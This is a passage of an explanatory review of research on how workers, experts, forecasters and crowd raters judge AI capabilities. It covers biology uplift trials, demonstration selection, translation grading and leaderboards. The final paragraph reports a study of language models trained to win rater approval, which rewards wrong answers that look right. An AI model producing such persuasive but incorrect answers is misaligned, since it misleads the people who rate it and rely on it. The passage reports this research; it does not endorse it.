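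People who knew a job firsthand were not always cautious about AI. The specialists rated computer programming, which many of them do themselves, as work that mostly needed no human involvement. They rated human involvement as essential only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers. Editors were the only workers who mostly gave their own jobs that rating. These ratings describe the AI systems of early 2025, and some would probably be different now.

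Workers in the same occupation may picture different work when they read the same task description. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) gives the example of designers reading "formulating basic layout designs". In WORKBank, the task itself accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much workers wanted automation, once Shao and colleagues had allowed for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. Most of the rest came from differences between people that those measures did not capture, or from chance. Some occupations had only ten respondents, so their averages are rough.

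Finding out whose view of AI was more accurate would require running AI systems on the tasks that both groups rated. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *JobBench*. They built 130 tests from duties that workers in 35 occupations most wanted to delegate, such as checking facts against several sources for a reporter. A system earned credit for a line of reasoning only if every step was correct. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tests.

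This score cannot settle the disagreement, because Li and colleagues chose duties that workers wanted to hand over and deliberately made the tests difficult. A fair check would need a random sample of WORKBank tasks at their usual difficulty. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) suggests instead having workers describe what their jobs require, then testing whether an AI system meets those requirements. Workers can describe their own work even if they are poorly placed to predict how an AI system will perform.

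### A laboratory trial with forecasts made in advance

Unlike WORKBank, a 2025 trial of hands-on biology provides a measured result to compare with people's judgements. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use only the internet, while the 77 in the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

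Participants worked on five tasks in an equipped laboratory, without instruction, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: culturing cells, molecular cloning and producing a low-risk virus. The scientists who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

Only 5 of the 76 people without language models completed all three tasks (6.6%), compared with 4 of the 77 people with them (5.2%). The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have considerably reduced the success rate, had no effect or more than doubled it. A trial of this size and success rate had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

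Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome before it was known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows each group's median forecast and the success rates the trial team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
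|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups | – |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Trial team's assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The differences between forecasts are differences between medians, so they may not match the gain that a typical member of the group expected.

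Every group with a reported median expected language models to help. The people who knew laboratory work best made the least accurate forecasts. For beginners who had only the internet, the superforecasters' forecast was within two percentage points of the actual success rate, while the virologists expected more than four times as many to succeed as did.

The groups are too small to rank with much confidence. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not differ, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with all other forecasters, the p-value was 0.179 for the internet-only forecast and 0.065 for the forecast with language models. When they compared the superforecasters with both groups of experts together, the p-values for the same two forecasts were 0.727 and 0.239, respectively.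 These tests compare averages, which a few extreme forecasts can distort, while the table shows medians.

Parry and colleagues also redrew the samples at random many times to see whether the order of the medians would hold. In more than 75% of the draws, the superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. That order is therefore likely but far from certain, and a single trial is too little evidence to conclude that forecasting skill generally beats knowledge of the subject.

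In a second survey three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results. Their median forecast for people with language models was then 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if repeated in 2030. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major disease outbreak caused by people, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), considered the measurement of beginners' unaided success especially valuable because experts had long disagreed about it.

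### What held the beginners back

The language models probably helped a little. Active Site, the nonprofit behind the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that people with language models did better on four of the five tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
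| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, although the one for cell culture came close (p = 0.059). People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had planned. It still suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none and that a very large one is unlikely.

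The difficulty came partly from the need for tacit skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which makes sense if people learn manual work more easily by watching than by reading. The models could give advice, but the beginners had to carry it out and notice when something had gone wrong.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. In molecular cloning, the language models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, even though this knowledge can be written down. The experts were right that beginners would lack tacit skill but partly wrong about where it would matter.

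Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those who had the models became less convinced that they were helping. People without AI may have imagined it solving whatever problem they were stuck on, whereas people who could use it saw the problems it left unsolved.

The trial may also understate what the models could do for a skilled user. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand, but 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. The co-author writing for METR notes that such a trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so heavier use alone might not have improved the results.

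### Larger gains on a screen

Beginners gained much more from language models when the work required no laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds switched between working with and without the models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without the models.

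Language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues say the models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On a test of practical virology problems, beginners scored 5.1% without language models and 27.7% with them, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Beginners with language models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

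The comparison with experts was unequal because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the beginners had plenty of time. The language models often did better alone than with a beginner. On a molecular biology test, they scored 49.2% alone, compared with 25.3% for beginners who used them. Beginners were also poor judges of the answers. Those with language models scored only about 45% when they said they were completely certain.

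Language models did not help beginners on one long virology task. Beginners scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone had received the scientific paper on which the task was based, so there was less for the models to find. This result suggests that some of the gain on other tasks came from finding information quickly, but it is less reliable because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions.

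The two studies used models from the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better AI does not explain the larger gains on on-screen tasks. The requirement to complete three laboratory tasks in a row does not explain the difference either. Even on cell culture alone, where the models seemed most useful, people who had them succeeded only 1.25 times as often as people who didn't.

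The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to tacit skill. They used different participants and different standards of success, and unaided beginners found the screen-based questions extremely hard, which left more room for improvement. Physical work is still the most obvious difference. Someone who knew only the screen-based results would have expected too much in the laboratory. By contrast, forecasters predicting AI's own scores on written tests have more often expected too little.

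### Misjudging beginners and misjudging AI

The laboratory forecasts let readers separate errors about beginners from errors about AI. A forecast of success with language models can be too high because the forecaster overestimated beginners' ability, how much AI would help them, or both. The forecast for the internet-only group shows what people believed about beginners, and the difference between the two forecasts shows roughly how much they thought AI would add.

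| | Error in forecast with language models | Part due to misjudging beginners | Part due to misjudging AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | +11 points | +1 point | +9 points |
| Virologists | +35 points | +23 points | +11 points |

The virologists and superforecasters overestimated AI's help by similar amounts. About two-thirds of the virologists' error came from expecting too much of beginners, while almost all of the superforecasters' error came from expecting too much of AI.

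This supports the idea that insiders forget how hard their work is for a beginner. A forecast that 30% of people will complete all three tasks implies that at least 30% will complete each one. Among the 76 people without language models, 18% completed molecular cloning and 12% completed virus production. Given the small size of that group, the true success rate for all three tasks could plausibly be as high as about 15%, but not 30%. However, the virologists' median comes from only 17 people, and other virologists might have been more cautious. The trial team, which had consulted experts and run pilot tests, also assumed far too high a success rate for unaided beginners.

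The evidence that outsiders overrate AI because they overlook hidden work is weaker. If that were the main problem, the superforecasters should have expected a much larger gain from AI than the virologists did, but they expected a slightly smaller one. Both groups may have relied too much on written tests, on which AI was already outperforming experts, and so overlooked the physical work those tests leave out. WORKBank's results are consistent with outsiders overlooking difficult steps, but they cannot show that this happened, because nobody measured how well AI could do the tasks.

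The trial's small size also affects the two errors differently. At the upper end of the confidence interval, language models would have raised the success rate by roughly 11 points, from 6.6% to about 17%. Both groups' expectations of AI would then have been about right, but the virologists would still have overestimated what beginners could do without AI.

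## Generalising from demonstrations and a few trials

Most people who judge what AI can do have seen it do something. They may have asked a chatbot a few questions, watched a company's video or come across a screenshot of an absurd mistake. To judge whether it can do any other task, they have to generalise from those few examples, and they generalise much as they would about a person.

With people, this works well. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak pupils get 80% and 10%. After a single answer, the teacher should revise the chance that the pupil is strong as follows:

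| | Pupil answers correctly | Pupil answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 55% | 9% |
| Hard question | 86% | 31% |

A teacher learns most about a pupil when the pupil fails an easy question or solves a hard one. But the teacher's inferences from these results are sound only if the pupil finds the same questions hard as other pupils do.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people apply the same reasoning to AI, a habit they call human projection. In their model, people think of an AI system as having a single level of ability, and they judge how hard a task is for it partly by how hard the task is for humans:

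Perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The number λ (lambda) is the degree of projection. At 0, people judge the AI without reference to what humans find hard, and at 1 they assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for the AI.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's human difficulty as the share of adult crowd raters who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered 82% correctly. It got about a fifth wrong at every level of human difficulty, a pattern none of the human test-takers showed.

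Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 crowd raters to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Everyone tried the questions first and earned a small bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the first group gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being right, almost exactly its success rate. But they overestimated it on the easiest questions, where they gave it about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they gave it 65%.

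A question's difficulty for humans affected predictions about ChatGPT about half as much as predictions about people. If 60% of people missed a question instead of 10%, the predicted chance of success fell by about 16 points for ChatGPT and 33 points for a person. People may project human difficulty onto ChatGPT only partly, or they may project it fully but think of ChatGPT as an excellent mathematician. The second explanation has some support, because the tenth of raters who were most optimistic about *people* predicted almost the same results for them as raters did for ChatGPT.

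In another part of the experiment, raters estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering a hard question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and then revised their estimate. According to the fitted trend, a success on a very hard question raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Raters revised their opinions of people in the same direction. The difficulty of the question ChatGPT had passed or failed should not have affected how they revised their estimates for it.

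Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this a bias. Human difficulty is a sensible first guess for someone who knows little about an AI system. A person who judged every task separately would avoid the error but learn much more slowly. How much harm projection does depends on how closely the difficulty of tasks for AI matches their difficulty for people. On the deliberately awkward questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for AI, so projection would have been worse than no guide.

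### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Projection affects decisions about where to use AI, because someone who believes in a single scale of ability will conclude that an AI system that beats people at one of two kinds of task must also beat them at the other. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that people who project fully never settle on using AI for one kind of task and humans for the other, even when that would work best.

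They tested a milder version of this prediction with two sets of mathematics questions. Participants made 60 practice choices between a human and an AI and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who should answer ten final questions of each kind.

| Final choice | Success on easy questions | Success on hard questions | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
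| Humans for both | 78% | 23% | 10.1 |
| AI for both | 66% | 66% | 13.2 |
| Humans for easy, AI for hard | 78% | 66% | 14.4 |

Half the participants met an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The other half met a "black box" with no human traits. The AI's success rate was the same in both groups, but 34% of the people who met Morgan used it for everything, compared with 15% of those who met the black box. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice, which was to use the AI only for the hard questions (55% against 73%).

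These percentages come from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 was also less likely to use the black box for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice, so the result for overuse is firmer than the result for good decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in the earlier sample had misjudged which questions were hard for humans, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Overuse was also a small mistake here, losing about one correct answer in 20, while refusing to use the AI at all lost more than four.

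### Mistakes that no person would make

The same habit may affect how people react to an answer that doesn't address their question. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey picks its answers from a stock that people have checked, so when it goes wrong, it gives a good answer to a different question.

Some of these mix-ups look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a distracted person might explain where in the car to install one. That answer is useless, but a review of baby food brands would be equally useless and much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated both answers equally unhelpful but one a far more reasonable misunderstanding.

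They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful conversations followed by two failures, with one group seeing the reasonable failures and the other the strange ones. Dewey's expected accuracy and parents' trust in it fell in both groups, but expected accuracy fell 80% more and trust 75% more among those who saw the strange failures. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose the chatbot. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it, or about 15 people and 6 people.

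The difference in trust is well established, but the evidence for a difference in later use comes from very few people. The experiment also doesn't show how low trust should have fallen. Most of Dewey's answers were useful, and a strange mismatch is weak evidence about a system that finds answers by comparing texts. Strange failures may be better evidence about other systems. For example, the owner of an AI agent that handles invoices has good reason to worry if it suddenly starts discussing baby food.

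### From one answer to another

Most of the things people ask of AI cannot be ranked by difficulty the way mathematics questions can. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across 79 kinds of task, from law and chemistry to puzzles. A crowd rater estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

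For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, did not affect what they expected on arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would do so. BERT predicted that a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another randomly chosen question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

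People also expected a model to do equally well on similar questions, which often misled them. Meta's Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in research, describes a related problem called "potemkin understanding", in which a model may define a metaphor perfectly but fail to recognise one. That would be very odd in a person.

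This can make a stronger model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who tries the first model gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. A user who sees the second model solve advanced calculus problems gives it all their mathematics, including basic calculus, so a larger share of its work is wrong.

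To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers varied the penalty for mistakes. Suppose a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses *α* (alpha). If *b* is the user's estimate of the chance that the model is right, using the model makes sense when *b* > *α*(1 − *b*), or *b* > *α*/(1 + *α*). The threshold is 50% if a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, and 99% if it loses 99 times as much.

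Vafa and colleagues gave the estimates credit for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones, weighting doubt by *α*. A perfect score is 1, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.5 at every threshold.

| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (largest version) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (a small early model) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

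GPT-4 had the best score of eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a lot. The researchers conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction. But the gap between the best and worst scores at the 99% threshold is only 0.013. That gap is based on 500 pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would believe, so it could be due to chance.

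The scores in the right-hand column are all low, which matters more than their order. At that threshold, a score depends almost entirely on the questions the model gets wrong, and scores of about 0.38 mean that people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. When mistakes are serious, saying 50% every time would have scored better. A stronger model could in theory do worse, but this experiment is weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

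### Whether the findings still hold

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and neither appears to have been directly replicated with current ones. The specific errors have probably changed. Gemini 4 Carbon is almost always right on mathematical questions when it reasons at length, so people who still expected it to answer 65% of hard school questions and 90% of easy ones correctly would be far too pessimistic about the hard ones and nearly right about the easy ones. People could still generalise from what humans find difficult, but their errors would more consistently be underestimates.

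In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) avoided the problem of ageing models by writing the AI's answers in advance. Their 240 crowd raters did ten rounds of each of three tasks with one assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. After every round, the raters saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

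Participants carried their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh on each task as the rational choice. This is debatable, because someone who has watched a system fail repeatedly has some reason to doubt it on other tasks. But in this experiment, doubts formed during the grammar task would have been misplaced in the picture task.

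Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, required. Suppose someone expects 80% accuracy and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, eight of them right. The assistant then gets three out of ten right. Under Bayes' rule, the new estimate should be 11 out of 20, or 55%. Someone who revised half as much would estimate about 68%, still more than twice the 30% the assistant scored.

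People carried over much more in this newer experiment than in the one by Vafa and colleagues, where a single answer usually changed nothing. Ten answers with feedback are enough to form a general opinion of a system, unlike one answer about a television comedy. The newer experiment supports the broader idea that people generalise about AI as a whole, although it did not test whether they are guided by how hard humans find a task.

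### The same model with a different description

People often form an opinion of a model before they use it, based on advertising, a ranking or its name. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) measured how long such an opinion lasts in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 crowd raters one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. The raters then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

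Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 5.33 among those who had read the accurate description and 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. The ratings moved closer together after people used the model for three short tasks, but a gap remained. Some of that gap is reasonable, since three short tasks are little evidence against a published ranking.

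The factors that changed people's minds are harder to justify. Ratings rose when the model had exceeded expectations or when people had grown more confident in working with it, but they had no detectable link with the quality of the finished work. Quality was higher with better models, and the description made no significant difference to it. However, GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human judges, who agreed just as weakly with one another. Scores this noisy could hide a modest link between quality and ratings.

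The description also changed how people tested the model. On the phrases task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages, often just asking it to try again, while those who expected a weak one wrote longer messages that built on its suggestions. Two people with different expectations may therefore see different behaviour from the same model, and each can find some evidence for what they already believed.

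### Why one success proves so little

A demonstration presents a performance that somebody has chosen, along with a flattering description. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that succeeds 20% of the time therefore has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

| Success rate | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
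|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | almost 100% |

Suppose someone watching a company's demonstration video thinks the system is equally likely to be poor, succeeding 20% of the time, or good, succeeding 90% of the time. If the company announced a single try in advance and it worked, the chance that the system is good rises to 82%. If the company filmed up to 20 tries and published a success, the video could look identical, but the chance rises only to 50.3%, because a poor system would almost certainly have succeeded at least once too.

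Companies can also choose which tasks to show. Retrying a failed task may not produce a success, because AI models often fail the same questions every time. But if a system can reliably do a fifth of the tasks its makers might show, trying 20 of them will almost always find one it can do, and it can then repeat that task reliably live on stage. The system really can do the task, but viewers are mistaken if they see it do something hard for a human and assume it can do everything that humans find easier.

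Some people may not think to ask how many times a system was tried. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot and then interviewed them. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later, provided the underlying sources had not changed. Someone who believes this may take one success as proof of a lasting ability.

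A well-known Tesla demonstration left out facts that viewers needed. In October 2016, the company published a video of a car driving itself through Californian streets, with a caption that said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to a January 2023 Reuters report, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the team had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken control during test runs, and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park itself.

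In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond aloud, in real time, to a person's drawings and hand gestures. Google told Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and written prompts instead. In one scene, Gemini appeared to recognise rock, paper, scissors from hand movements. According to Google's own account of the test, the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that this was a game.

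The Tesla video hid failed attempts and the Google video hid the help its system received, so neither system had shown the ability under the conditions viewers thought they were seeing. Nobody seems to have surveyed viewers before and after, so we don't know how much the videos changed what people believed.

### When the first impression is bad

The failures people see are selected too. A chatbot that answers 99% of questions correctly will still give millions of users many wrong answers, and people share the silliest. ChatGPT's inability to count the letter *r* in "strawberry" became famous in 2024. If people assume that AI finds the same things hard as humans do, a mistake that a child would not make should lower their opinion of AI far more than an error in tax law.

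The idea that people give up on machines too readily is older than chatbots. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which people became less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. This can be consistent with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured different things. Someone can lower their estimate of a machine's accuracy only slightly and still decide not to use it.

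A bad impression can also outlast the system that caused it. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. People who gave up on a free chatbot in 2023 may therefore still judge much better models by its mistakes. No experiment seems to have tested this by following such people as they moved to a newer model.

Low opinions of AI are especially hard to correct because people who hold them stop trying it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, not using AI at all is always a stable outcome, because someone who never uses it sees no results that could prove them wrong, however pessimistic they are. An optimist who uses AI every day at least has the chance to notice its failures.

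Experienced users may also explain failures away. The students Seymour and colleagues interviewed already knew other chatbots or voice assistants. When Copilot gave a poor answer, they often blamed themselves, thinking a better prompt would have worked. They were sometimes right, but a person who blames every failure on the prompt won't learn from failures what the system can't do.

### Whether experience or expertise helps

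There is little data on whether heavy users judge AI better than light users. Morabito and colleagues found that the description affected people's ratings about equally, regardless of how often they used chatbots or how comfortable they were with them. With only 162 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Biswas and colleagues found that people who scored higher on AI literacy expected more of the assistant before seeing it work. That could reflect knowledge or just enthusiasm, but the assistant followed a script, so people couldn't have predicted its accuracy from what they knew about real models.

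Experience can also make people less optimistic, as it did for the beginners who used language models in the laboratory trial. These studies can't show whether experience makes people more accurate, because none of them asked light and heavy users to predict a current model's results and then checked whose predictions were closer.

Knowing the subject protects people from being misled by an AI system's early successes, but may leave them more swayed by its early failures. In an experiment from before chatbots became common, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) found that novices always overestimated a system's accuracy, apparently because they could not spot its errors. People with experience of the subject were more sceptical. They adjusted their trust as they went along if the system began well, but if it began badly, their trust started low and stayed low.

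A translator may therefore be less impressed than a crowd rater by a polished demonstration, but also slower to forgive an early blunder. One experiment with an older kind of system cannot establish this for language models. There seem to be no comparable measurements for AI researchers or superforecasters. AI researchers know that AI's abilities are uneven, but they may still overgeneralise, because knowing about an error does not always prevent it and they see more demonstrations than anyone else. A simple way to find out would be to repeat the mathematics experiment, with each group predicting which questions a current model gets right.

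## Grading finished work: crowd raters against professionals

Someone who grades finished work can read the translation, story or spreadsheet and does not have to predict anything. If the grader doesn't know whether a person or an AI made it, advertising and past disappointments with AI should influence the grade less. Grading still goes wrong when the work contains faults the grader cannot see.

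### Translation

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd raters had scored translations one sentence at a time, and their scores for the machine and for the professionals differed by no more than chance could explain.

Later that year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators, who picked the better version without knowing which came from the machine. Their choices depended on how much of the text they read. The table shows which version they thought conveyed the original meaning better.

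| | Chose the machine | No preference | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The machine's lead on single sentences was small enough to be chance, but it trailed on whole articles by too much for chance to explain. Some mistakes are visible only when sentences are read together. For example, if a system gives the same company two different names in one article, each sentence can look fine by itself.

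Also in 2018, Antonio Toral and colleagues found that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-professionals did. They noticed that some of the Chinese test material had been translated from English, which made it easier to translate back.

In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google asked professionals to regrade the leading systems from a 2020 translation competition. The professionals marked every error in its full context. A major error usually took five points off the score and a minor one took off one. A clumsy translation with three minor errors would lose three points, while a smooth one that dropped the word "not" from a sentence about a drug's safety would lose five. But a reader who could not check the original would prefer the smooth one.

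By this count, the human translations were better than every machine translation. The competition's ranking, which relied on crowd raters, had put some machines above some of the humans. Professionals using a simple seven-point scale came closer to the error-based ranking than crowd raters using the same scale, so the method alone does not explain the difference. Some automatic measures also agreed with the professionals better than the crowd did.

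Untrained raters give a lot of weight to fluency because they can judge it from the English alone, whereas checking a translation's accuracy requires comparing it with the Chinese. Fluency is often a fair guide to accuracy with human writers, since people who write clearly about a subject usually know something about it, but language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

Current models translate far better than the outdated systems in these studies. The problem with the raters remains, and it gets worse as the text becomes more fluent, because fewer of the remaining errors are obvious.

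### Fiction

A short story has no original to check it against, so when expert and lay readers disagree about one, they may just have different tastes. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had writers from leading creative writing programmes, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Trained writers and lay readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

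The results below are odds ratios. A value of 1 means raters had no preference, a value below 1 means they preferred the human passage, and a value above 1 means they preferred the AI passage.

| | AI with written instructions and examples | AI after fine-tuning on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
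| Lay readers | Mixed results | Shift towards the AI |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen texts, in this case one author's complete works. The trained writers strongly preferred human work before fine-tuning but preferred AI work after it. The median cost of fine-tuning was $81 per author.

The trained writers may have disliked the first set of AI passages because they were full of clichés, or because they sounded like AI. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, since fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the typical AI style. The best automatic detectors flagged 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. The experts' first verdict was still informative, because they noticed a difference on which lay readers were divided. But it applied to one way of using the models, and would have been wrong as a judgment of what AI could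 write. Passages of 450 words also cannot show whether a model could keep a novel coherent.

### Public voting

Crowd judgements have had the most influence through public voting sites. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote.

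To turn millions of such votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then:

Chance that A beats B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose A wins two-thirds of its votes against B, and B wins three-quarters of its votes against C. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit both results, since 6/(6 + 3) is two-thirds and 3/(3 + 1) is three-quarters. Voters have never compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 6/(6 + 1), or 86%, of the votes. With real votes, no set of strengths fits perfectly, so a computer finds the set that makes the recorded votes most likely. The published ratings put these strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

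A single rating doesn't show how a model's abilities vary between tasks. C might beat A at programming and lose at everything else, and the rating would depend on the mix of requests visitors typed. Voters may also reward qualities that have little to do with being right. In August 2024, the organisers added the length and formatting of the answers to their formula, to estimate how people would have voted if both answers had looked alike. Length had by far the largest effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell in the corrected ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction may go too far, because some long answers win by being more complete.

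Companies can also choose what to enter. In April 2025, Meta took second place with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The publicly released version later came 32nd. Also in April, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before Llama 4's launch. The organisers disputed parts of the report.

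Private testing raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance moves each rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-rated of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead raises the chance of winning a contest only from 50% to 53%, but models near the top are often less than 20 points apart. If the versions differ in style, the company can also pick the one voters like most, and the gain can be much larger.

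The votes are still useful. In an early check by the organisers, experts who verified the answers agreed with the voters in 72% to 83% of cases, and with one another in 79% to 90%. For everyday requests, the person who asked the question is often a good judge of the answer. But like the translation raters, voters miss errors that take knowledge or time to find.

### Training a model to win approval

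AI companies also use people's ratings to train models, which rewards any answer people approve of, including wrong answers that look right. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect on the raters. They trained small language models to win approval for answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

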